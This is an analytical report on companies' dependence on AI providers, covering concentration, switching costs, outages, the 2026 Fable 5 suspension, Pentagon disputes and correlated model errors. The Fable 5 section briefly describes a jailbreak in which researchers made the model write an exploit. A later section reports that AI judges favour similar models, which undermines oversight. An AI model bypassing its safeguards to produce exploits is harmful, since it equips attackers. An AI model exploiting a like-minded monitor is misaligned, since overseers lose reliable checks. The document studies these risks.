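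Dependence on outside suppliers has grown faster than autonomy. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among the systems that firms classed as highly material, or most important to their business, the third-party share rose from 35% to 53% in two years. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, adds that highly material systems fell from 16% to 7% of all systems, but that their number rose. The number of highly material systems supplied by third parties must therefore have grown by at least half.

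Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Only 24% reported deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. More than half (54%) had difficulty applying their usual model checks to vendors' models. These firms have specialist risk teams and regulators who ask about suppliers, so a retailer would probably know even less about the model behind its refund agent.

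The three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three accounted for 73% of cloud providers, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers. The 44% probably understates the top three's share of today's foundation models, because foundation models made up only 17% of the AI uses that firms reported in 2024, and the rest included older kinds of model. By 2026, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems.

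Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives more recent figures for model suppliers, from an international survey. Of the financial companies surveyed, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of these financial companies, close to the UK result.

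The UK survey has several limits. Firms reported their own data, and the regulators warn that changes in the respondents and questions make comparisons with earlier years less reliable. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, so the 39% from third parties largely reflects a few heavy users. The 79% is based on the number of relationships, not spending, so a small trial on Google's cloud counts as much as all of a bank's computing on Amazon's.

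The 39% figure may also understate dependence, because a system a bank built itself can still rely on another company's model. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial companies used internal processes built on outside foundation models.

Other industries appear to buy more of their AI. Tully and colleagues found that US businesses bought 76% of their AI applications in 2025, up from 53% a year earlier, and built the rest. The definitions differ from the UK survey's, but large banks plausibly build more than most companies do because they have their own engineers and sensitive data.

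### Hidden shared suppliers

A buyer can split its spending among several vendors and still depend on one company. Suppose the retailer spends the same amount on four AI products, each from a different vendor, for refunds, fraud checks, stock orders and advertising. The index for its direct suppliers is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If three of the vendors use Anthropic's models and the fourth uses OpenAI's, the index for model developers is 75² + 25² = 6,250. If all four vendors run on Amazon's cloud, the index for cloud companies is 10,000.

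The retailer's invoices show only the four vendors. To find the others, the retailer would need each vendor's list of suppliers, and some vendors say little about the models they use. Even a company that advertises its own model may have built it on another developer's work. Tully and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes programming software, built its internal model on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cursor's model could inherit any weaknesses in Qwen.

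Market share can also overstate dependence, since many buyers use several models. The Cambridge percentages for the four developers add up to 183, so the average financial company used almost two of them. Andreessen Horowitz also cites data on about 1,000 businesses, of which around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both. Whether this protects them depends on how they divide the work. If a company uses one model for programming and another for customer service, losing either model would interrupt that work unless the other could take over.

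### Substitutability

Substitutability is how quickly and fully one provider can be replaced by another. It has two parts, the time it takes to switch and the quality lost afterwards. Suppose a provider disappears, a replacement takes *T* days to bring into service, and it then does a fraction *q* of the work as well as the original did. Over a period of *D* days, the buyer loses the equivalent of

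*T* + (1 − *q*)(*D* − *T*)

days of normal work.

Half of the retailer's AI budget might go to a model that its vendor can replace in one day, with 95% of the work done as well as before. If that model were lost, the retailer would lose about 2.5 days of work over a 30-day month. Another 2% of the budget might go to a small company whose software connects the refund agent to an old stock system. If replacing that software took 20 days and the new version handled 90% of the work, the retailer would lose 21 days, more than eight times as much. ASML is a similar case in the chip industry, where decades of specialised engineering make a replacement very hard to build.

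Models seem to be the easiest of the main layers to replace. Menlo Ventures (2025), which surveyed 150 technical decision-makers that summer, describes changing model vendor as relatively easy but increasingly rare. Only 11% of respondents had done so in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same vendor and 23% hadn't changed models. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had already adopted the new Sonnet model, and use of an older one had fallen from 83% to 16%.

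These figures don't show how many of the other 89% could have changed vendor. A customer may stay because the product is good or because leaving is hard. Upgrading with the same vendor is also easier than changing vendor, since the new model usually accepts the same kind of request and the contract stays in place. Before switching to a different developer's model, the vendor of a refund agent would have to check that the new model interprets the returns policy in the same way.

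Switching clouds generally takes longer, because a company has to move its data, pay exit fees and rebuild anything that depends on its current cloud's own services. Replacing chip manufacturing capacity takes longer still, because a new factory takes years to build.

A provider that one customer can replace easily may still be hard for everyone to replace at once. If a developer with 40% of the market disappeared, its competitors would have to increase their output by two-thirds (40 ÷ 60) to serve all its customers. They may not have enough chips to do that, so market share still matters even when individual contracts are flexible. Actual losses of service are better evidence of how far customers can switch.

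### Rivalry and falling prices

Competition among model developers is intense. Menlo estimates that OpenAI had 50% of business spending in 2023, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. Two years later, Anthropic led and OpenAI had lost almost half its share. Shares can shift faster among new customers. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, on companies buying AI tools for the first time. In early December 2025, OpenAI received 60% of these buyers' combined spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The two were level by January, and in March 2026 Anthropic received over 73% of all first-time buyers' spending.

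Concentration stayed about the same even though the leading developer changed. The three developers' shares contributed 2,693 to the index in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025. Customers had a real choice, but mostly among the same few companies. This competition pushes developers to keep their prices low and their models good. It gives customers less protection against a sudden failure, because those who haven't prepared a second model can't switch that day.

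Prices have also fallen sharply. Menlo found that individual models had become as much as ten times cheaper, but that customers moved to the best new model and paid its price instead of saving money by staying with an old one. A monopolist would have little reason to cut prices this fast, so the cuts are good evidence that the developers don't yet have monopoly power. Lower prices also mean that a customer could afford to test a second model regularly.

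Gambacorta and Shreeti are more worried about effects across layers. A company with its own cloud can train better models, then use data from the people using them to improve the next ones. Google is already in this position. They acknowledge that this advantage depends on how valuable the extra data is, and that cheaper training could let new developers in. Competition authorities could also act on exit fees or bundled services.

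### How good are the open-weight alternatives?

Open-weight models protect customers against losing access to a model, but businesses have been slow to adopt them. According to Menlo, their share of US business use fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in late 2025, and Chinese open-weight models accounted for only 1% of total use. In mid-2025, Menlo estimated that the performance of open-weight models was nine to 12 months behind that of the best closed ones. It attributed the slow adoption to this gap, the difficulty of running the models, and businesses' reluctance to use Chinese suppliers.

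The choice of models has widened since then. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 and passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, did better than Ergo on two coding tests. In Europe, the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October.

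On those results, Ergo fails 35% of tasks and Opus 5.5 fails 15%. If the costs are per attempt, Ergo still costs about an eighth as much for each task it completes, but somebody has to catch more than twice as many failures. That may be acceptable for code, which engineers can test, but it is worse for a refund agent, whose mistakes go straight to customers. A coding test also doesn't measure how well any of these models would handle a doubtful claim about a torn coat.

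A customer that holds a model's weights still depends on the lower layers. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Storing them at one byte each takes about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which requires at least 13 of Nvidia's widely used 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Most retailers would have to rent that much computing power, probably from one of the three large cloud companies.

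## What happens when a provider fails or withdraws a model?

Customers can lose an AI service because of a technical fault, a security compromise, a government order, a decision by the provider, or the provider's financial collapse. The cause largely determines how much warning they get and how long the loss lasts.

| Cause | Warning | How long the loss lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | None | Usually minutes or hours | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
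| Security compromise | None, and customers may notice late | Hours to remove the bad software, longer to replace stolen keys | LiteLLM, March 2026 |
| Government order | Hours to months | Weeks, or indefinitely | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Retirement of a model | Usually weeks | Permanent | Older models in GitHub Copilot |
| New terms or a silent change | Days, or none | Until the provider reverses it | Hidden limits on Fable 5 |
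| Restricted access | Most customers never get the model | Until the provider widens access | Claude Mythos |
| Financial failure | Often months of visible trouble, but perhaps only days of notice | Permanent, unless a buyer continues the service | Humane, February 2025 |

### Outages in networks and clouds

On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, left many people unable to open ChatGPT or Claude, although neither model had a fault. According to Cloudflare, its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused duplicate entries in a file that helps identify automated visitors. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that directs traffic, causing that software to crash. The outage began at 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working normally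 by 17:06.

A month earlier, a fault at Amazon Web Services took down the AI search engine Perplexity and many other products. Amazon traced the fault to two automated processes that updated the internet address of a database service in Virginia. The processes interfered with each other and left the address blank, so other software could not find the database. Engineers corrected the address within about three hours. But Amazon's system for starting new servers also relied on the database and had built up a backlog, so some services did not fully recover until about 14 hours after the fault began.

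A fault can also affect only one model. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, sells a programming assistant called Copilot that offers models from several developers. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) describes four and a half hours of errors on 16 July, which GitHub attributes to an upstream model provider. On average, 1.4% of requests failed, with a peak of 30.85%. Copilot's other models had no significant problems, so users could switch to one of them or let Copilot choose a model. A second upstream fault affected the same model two weeks later, according to GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026).

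An average error rate of 1.4% is a minor nuisance for someone asking one question. For an agent that makes 50 requests to finish a task, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.986^50 ≈ 0.51,

if the errors are independent. About half its tasks would hit an error. Most agents can simply send a failed request again, but one that cannot would be far less reliable than the average suggests.

### Availability along a chain

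The retailer's refund agent needs the vendor's product, the model and the cloud to work at the same time. Suppose each is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently. The agent is then available for

0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.985,

or 98.5% of the time. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the retailer loses about 131 hours of service, compared with 44 if it relied on only one of the three.

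The failures may not be independent, because the vendor's product and the model may run on the same cloud. If all three services always failed together, the retailer would lose only 44 hours. Sharing a cloud can therefore reduce the total time lost, but a backup on that cloud would fail too. How the hours are distributed also matters. The retailer might hardly notice 131 hours spread over short breaks at night, but a single outage of that length would last five and a half days.

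### The LiteLLM compromise

Some companies connect to models through a gateway, software that sends each request to a chosen model and can redirect it if that model fails. The gateway can also fail. Adding it as a fourth service with 99.5% availability would raise the yearly downtime to about 174 hours, unless redirecting requests avoided enough model failures to offset the downtime it added.

LiteLLM is a popular free gateway library. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on the main public repository for Python software. On computers that installed them, these versions searched for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent what they found to the attackers. The repository's staff removed both versions within hours.

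Removing the software did not make the stolen credentials safe. A gateway often holds a company's keys for several model providers, so an attacker who steals the keys can use all those accounts. The company then has to cancel and replace every key, and may have to stop its agents meanwhile. Companies that automatically installed the newest version were exposed, while those that had locked the software to an earlier version were not. Updating promptly protects against older flaws, though, so neither policy is safe in every case.

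### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. CXM's *What Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos Drama Really Means for Customer Experience Leaders* (2026) reports that the US government had already tried to stop the release.

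At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. US law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The law firm Steptoe identifies this rule as the reason nationality drove the shutdown. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. CXM reports that, by some accounts, the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

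The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the suspension as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available throughout.

The government's stated concern was national security. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their safeguards, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them.

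Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that developers could hardly release new models if governments recalled every model with a weakness of this kind. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants them to do so under a law with a transparent and fair process. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*, reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts also demanded that the government reverse the ban.

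The London law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's position awkward in *Who pulls the plug* (2026), because the company had advertised the model as exceptionally dangerous, then defended it by comparing what the bypass revealed with what ordinary models can do. The two claims are compatible if the bypass reached only the model's ordinary abilities. Anthropic's later tests support this, since every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and most of the public detail about the dispute comes from the company.

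The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, after an interruption of about 19 days. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer, so the length of the interruption depended partly on the supplier, even though the model and the government order were the same.

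Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what changed. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and users receive a notice. Anthropic also promised to:

- give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security,
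- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and share new safeguards for testing,
- provide staff and computing for joint research.

The restored model was therefore slightly different. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine programming. Within days, some users complained that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Customers that had tested the model in June would have had to retest it in July.

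### What customers lost

The documented effects were modest. GitHub suspended Fable 5 across Copilot on 12 June and apologised to users, who could still choose other Claude models (GitHub, 2026). Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, wrote that British companies had been testing the model and hospitals piloting it, but CXM's report names no hospital and describes no harm to patients.

Timing explains much of this. *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, a briefing from the business research company Gartner, notes that Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Few organisations could have rebuilt important work around it in that time. The episode is good evidence that a government can remove a model within hours, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if businesses had used the model for a year.

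Some customers may have been exposed to the loss of Fable 5 without having chosen it. Greenberg Traurig warns that software can automatically switch to a developer's latest release. A retailer whose vendor's software did this could have lost its refund agent on 12 June, while a competitor using Opus 4.8 could have kept its own running.

Customers would also have struggled to recover their losses. Mishcon de Reya says most agreements with AI providers allow suspension to comply with regulation. Lawyers at Bristows, cited by CXM, found that most vendors' standard terms leave the risk of such events with the customer.

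### The Defense Department removes Claude

Another part of the US government had been trying to stop using Claude since February. Anthropic had a $200 million military contract, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Defense Department's classified networks. One of its main tasks was searching and summarising intelligence reports.

Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and set a deadline of 27 February (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered government agencies to stop using its products and gave the military six months to phase them out (Fortune, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth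 declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously used against foreign companies.

The military had far more time than Fable 5's customers. A memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's technology, with exemptions only for critical work that had no viable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A second memo restarted the 180 days on 2 April, moving the deadline to 29 September, seven months after Hegseth's announcement.

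Even so, removal was difficult. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains that contractors could not always tell which of their software relied on Claude, just as the retailer may not know which models its vendors use.

A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure networks, told Scientific American that swapping models was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But each replacement needed security approval, and engineers had to disconnect Claude from existing software one piece at a time. Most businesses don't need approvals this strict, so a retailer could probably switch models in less time than the military's timetable allows.

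Courts have ruled differently on two separate designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Lin also blocked the wider ban on federal agencies using Claude. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on procurement security.

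The appeals court took seriously the possibility that a supplier could disrupt a military operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic replied that it has no remote kill switch, but the majority answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

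On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The designation stands in the meantime.

### Retirements and silent changes

Retirement is the most predictable way to lose a model, although the notice can be short. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 March that Copilot would drop Claude Sonnet 4, and removed it on 6 May after a five-day postponement. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (2026) gave 11 days' notice for a faster version of Opus 4.6. These dates apply only to Copilot, and a model may remain available elsewhere.

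The replacement may not last long either. GitHub had recommended Sonnet 4.6 to users losing Sonnet 4. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove Sonnet 4.6 for most users on 1 September, less than four months after Sonnet 4 users had to switch. It planned to remove five other models the same day. In organisations that restrict which models staff may use, an administrator may have to approve the replacement, so work could stop on the retirement date if nobody reads the notice.

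Customers can't prepare for a change they don't know about. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the company withdrew the policy the next day. An outage would alert a retailer to a problem, but a refund agent with a similar hidden limit would keep answering, and the retailer might blame its own instructions for the worse results.

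Providers can also keep a model available but change what customers pay. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, many subscribers could use it within their normal allowance only until 7 July and would then have to buy credits. After complaints, Anthropic extended full access to 12 July. That may be enough time for an individual to adjust, but many companies would struggle to approve a new budget so quickly.

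### Project Glasswing and selective access

Some organisations never get access to a provider's strongest model. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. It offered the model to roughly 40 vetted partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Glasswing partners later got Mythos 5 as well.

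There is a good security argument for this approach. If the companies that maintain widely used software can repair it before attackers have similar tools, everyone who uses that software benefits, including people outside the programme. But a company that maintains its own systems gets less help from those repairs, and may face attackers with comparable models before it has one for defence. Anthropic's choice of partners therefore affects which defenders can prepare first.

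In response to the June directive, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, so even the trusted partners it had individually chosen to use Mythos 5 lost access. On 26 June, the government allowed a partial return that gave access to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. International partners had to wait while Anthropic negotiated with officials. A foreign bank or hospital needs the US government's approval as well as Anthropic's to use such a model.

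### Could a provider run out of money?

If an AI provider fails financially, its hosted models stop running when nobody pays for the computing, whereas ordinary software installed on a company's own computers can keep running for years after its maker closes. When Humane, a start-up that sold a wearable AI device, agreed to sell most of its assets to HP in February 2025, it gave customers ten days' notice before the device stopped answering questions and making calls.

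Developers of the most capable models spend heavily on computing before they know how much customers will pay to use the models. Those that lose money depend on investors and lenders to cover their losses. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests in a developer that spends the money on that company's cloud services. If the developer's sales disappoint, the cloud company can lose both the value of its stake and a large customer.

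The Bank warns that these links make stress in one area more likely to spread to others. Customers could therefore see a developer and the cloud company it relies on come under financial pressure together, even if their technical systems are separate. The Bank is concerned mainly with markets and lenders and does not predict that any particular AI provider will fail.

One of the largest developers seems unlikely to close suddenly in the near term. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bove, and a company with valuable models and many paying customers would probably attract a buyer. But valuations can fall quickly, and the Bank reports repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. A developer short of cash could also raise prices, limit use or retire models that are too expensive to run instead of closing, so worse terms may be the first effect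 customers notice. Small vendors are more likely to close, and the retailer's refund agent depends on one of them as much as on the model.

### When agents have replaced the staff

An outage does more harm once an organisation has too few people to do the work themselves. Suppose the retailer receives 600 refund claims a day, and an employee can handle 30 a day without AI. While the agent only drafts decisions, 12 employees might process all 600 with its help. Once it pays most claims itself, three might be enough. In an outage, 12 employees could still handle 360 claims a day, but three could handle only 90.

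If the agent fails for *D* days, the number of unprocessed claims is

*D* × (600 − 30 × *n*),

where *n* is the number of employees. In an outage as long as Fable 5's, 19 days, the retailer with 12 employees would fall behind by 4,560 claims. With three employees, it would fall behind by 9,690. The same outage does more than twice the damage, although the retailer uses the same model and receives the same number of claims.

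People can also lose skill. If the three remaining employees had slowed to 20 claims a day, the backlog would rise to 10,260. In this example the loss of staff matters much more than the loss of speed, but the formula doesn't account for accuracy. Employees who rarely decide difficult claims may make more mistakes, and those who knew why the retailer made certain exceptions may have left.

Medicine provides some direct evidence of lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the centres adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients in two periods, so something else may have contributed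 to the fall. It also concerns a visual skill, which may fade differently from the judgement needed to settle a refund.

Switching to another model carries its own risk, because staff learn the faults of the one they use. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, told Scientific American that the bias may be slightly riskier early in a transition. Military analysts used to Claude may keep checking for its typical mistakes and miss the new model's. Gartner says a weaker model may not be an adequate substitute in a process that needs the strongest one available, and the work may have to "fail back" to people.

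A retailer could still be right to reduce its staff. Keeping nine extra employees at £30,000 each would cost £270,000 a year. In the example above, they would prevent 5,130 delayed claims during a 19-day outage, at about £53 a claim even if such an outage happened every year. The agent could also clear much of the backlog soon after it returned. A hospital can't make the same calculation for urgent scans, because a patient may come to serious harm before the service is back.

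## Do AI systems from different providers fail at the same time?

Systems from different providers can make the same mistake at the same time, even when every provider's service is running normally. These shared mistakes are harder to notice than an outage. If the models behind several retailers' refund agents all misjudge the same kind of claim, customers at all of those retailers get wrong answers and no alarm goes off.

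Engineers call the failure of several systems at once from one shared cause a common-cause failure. AI systems that are still running can fail together for three reasons:

- They run on the same model, so one flaw affects them all.
- They run on different models that learned from similar data by similar methods, so the models share some of their mistakes.
- They read one another's work, so an error in one can spread to the rest.

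Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise distinguish between agents that share weaknesses because their models are similar and agents that reinforce one another's errors. These problems need different remedies. Changing provider removes a shared model, but it may not remove mistakes that come from similar training or stop agents from copying what they read.

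### The chance that two systems fail together

Suppose the retailer has a second model check each of its refund agent's decisions. Each model is wrong about a fraction *p* of claims. The correlation between their failures, *r*, is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. By the definition of correlation,

*r* = (P(both fail) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

which rearranges to

P(both fail) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

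If two models are each wrong 1% of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong about 0.5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 0.01% of the time, so the correlation makes a joint failure about 50 times as likely.

| Correlation between failures | Claims that both models get wrong, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
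| 0.5 | About 50 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the number of joint failures. At a correlation of 0.5, the second model is still useful because it catches about half of the agent's 100 errors, but a retailer that assumed independence would expect one bad decision to get through when about 50 would. An average correlation can also mislead, because two models might fail independently on ordinary claims and almost always together on unusual ones, where the retailer most needs a second opinion.

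### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

In a monoculture, many decision-makers use the same or very similar models. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that firms can be worse off overall in a monoculture even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each firm's alternative. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) summarise the reason: a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm, but it makes the firms' failures coincide.

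A small hiring example shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of three applicants. One applicant is clearly the best and the other two are equally ordinary. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rely on its own recruiter or on an algorithm that both firms can buy:

- A recruiter ranks the best applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and last 20% of the time.
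- The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% of the time and last 15% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, they use the same ranking and hire the top two applicants. They miss the best applicant whenever the algorithm ranks her last, which is 15% of the time. If both use recruiters, the firm that chooses first misses her 40% of the time. The other firm's recruiter then separately judges the two remaining applicants and misses her in 30% of those cases. Both firms therefore miss her only 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time, although each recruiter is less accurate than the algorithm.

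Neither firm has a reason to keep its recruiter, though. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the best applicant.

| The firm uses | Competitor uses its recruiter | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm gives each firm a better chance whatever its competitor does. So both firms buy it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%.

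The loss is small and depends on the error rates. If the algorithm ranked the best applicant last only 10% of the time, two firms would do better sharing it than using separate recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a monoculture can cause this kind of harm, but they did not prove that it usually does.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

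One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, so a customer who bought both for variety would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Comparing these figures with random guessing exaggerates the similarity between models. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models trained on different data would agree more often than chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

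Their comparisons between pairs of models are better evidence, because every pair on a leaderboard faced the same tempting wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and two on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with an average model about five points more often. The questions may explain part of this, since accurate models miss only the hardest ones, which may have the most tempting wrong answers.

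Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allow for accuracy in a different way. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that they are similar. Their measure is

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>),

where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often the models agree and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. A value of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would. By this measure too, models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

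Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a large Llama model from Meta as right 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). If a retailer used one model to audit another, the auditor could likewise tend to approve errors it would have made itself.

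Gaps in shared data are one possible cause. Suppose several developers train models on the same *m* past claims, and a fraction *q* of valid claims are of an unusual kind, such as returns from a remote island that arrive weeks late. The chance that the data include no such claim is

(1 − *q*)^*m*.

If one claim in 1,000 is an island return and the developers share a random sample of 3,000 claims, the chance that the sample contains no island returns is about 5%. Cohen and colleagues show that in such a case every model can be accurate overall and still fail the same people, because the data contain nothing that distinguishes them. Training more models on the same claims would not help. If five developers each had their own random sample of 3,000 claims, the chance that all five samples lacked island returns would be about three in ten million.

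Taking the majority answer from several models helps less than it would if the models failed independently. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models failed independently and each was right 80% of the time, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. The weaker models in the group also lowered the vote's accuracy, so correlated errors don't explain the whole gap.

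A high correlation can also come from how researchers measure it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which Spiro takes as evidence that the three models act almost as one source. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked probabilities completely at random would have a correlation of 0.75 on this measure. The models did much better than random guessing, so 0.75 is not the right baseline, but the 0.77 alone is weak evidence of shared training. It also can't be used as *r* in the joint-failure formula, which concerns whether two systems fail, not how far their forecasts miss.

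### Similar traders in a simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues reported in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026) that a model's capability was a better predictor of correlated behaviour than its provider. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. For each model, they averaged five responses per scenario and estimated how strongly it traded on the price gap. They then compared the behaviour that the gap didn't explain across models. If two models both bought more than the gap predicted in the same scenarios, their unexplained behaviour was correlated.

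The seven models form 21 pairs. The higher a pair's average capability, the more closely the two models' unexplained behaviour matched, on two separate measures of general ability (*p* = 0.001 and *p* < 0.001). Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference (*p* = 0.39 and 0.28). Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

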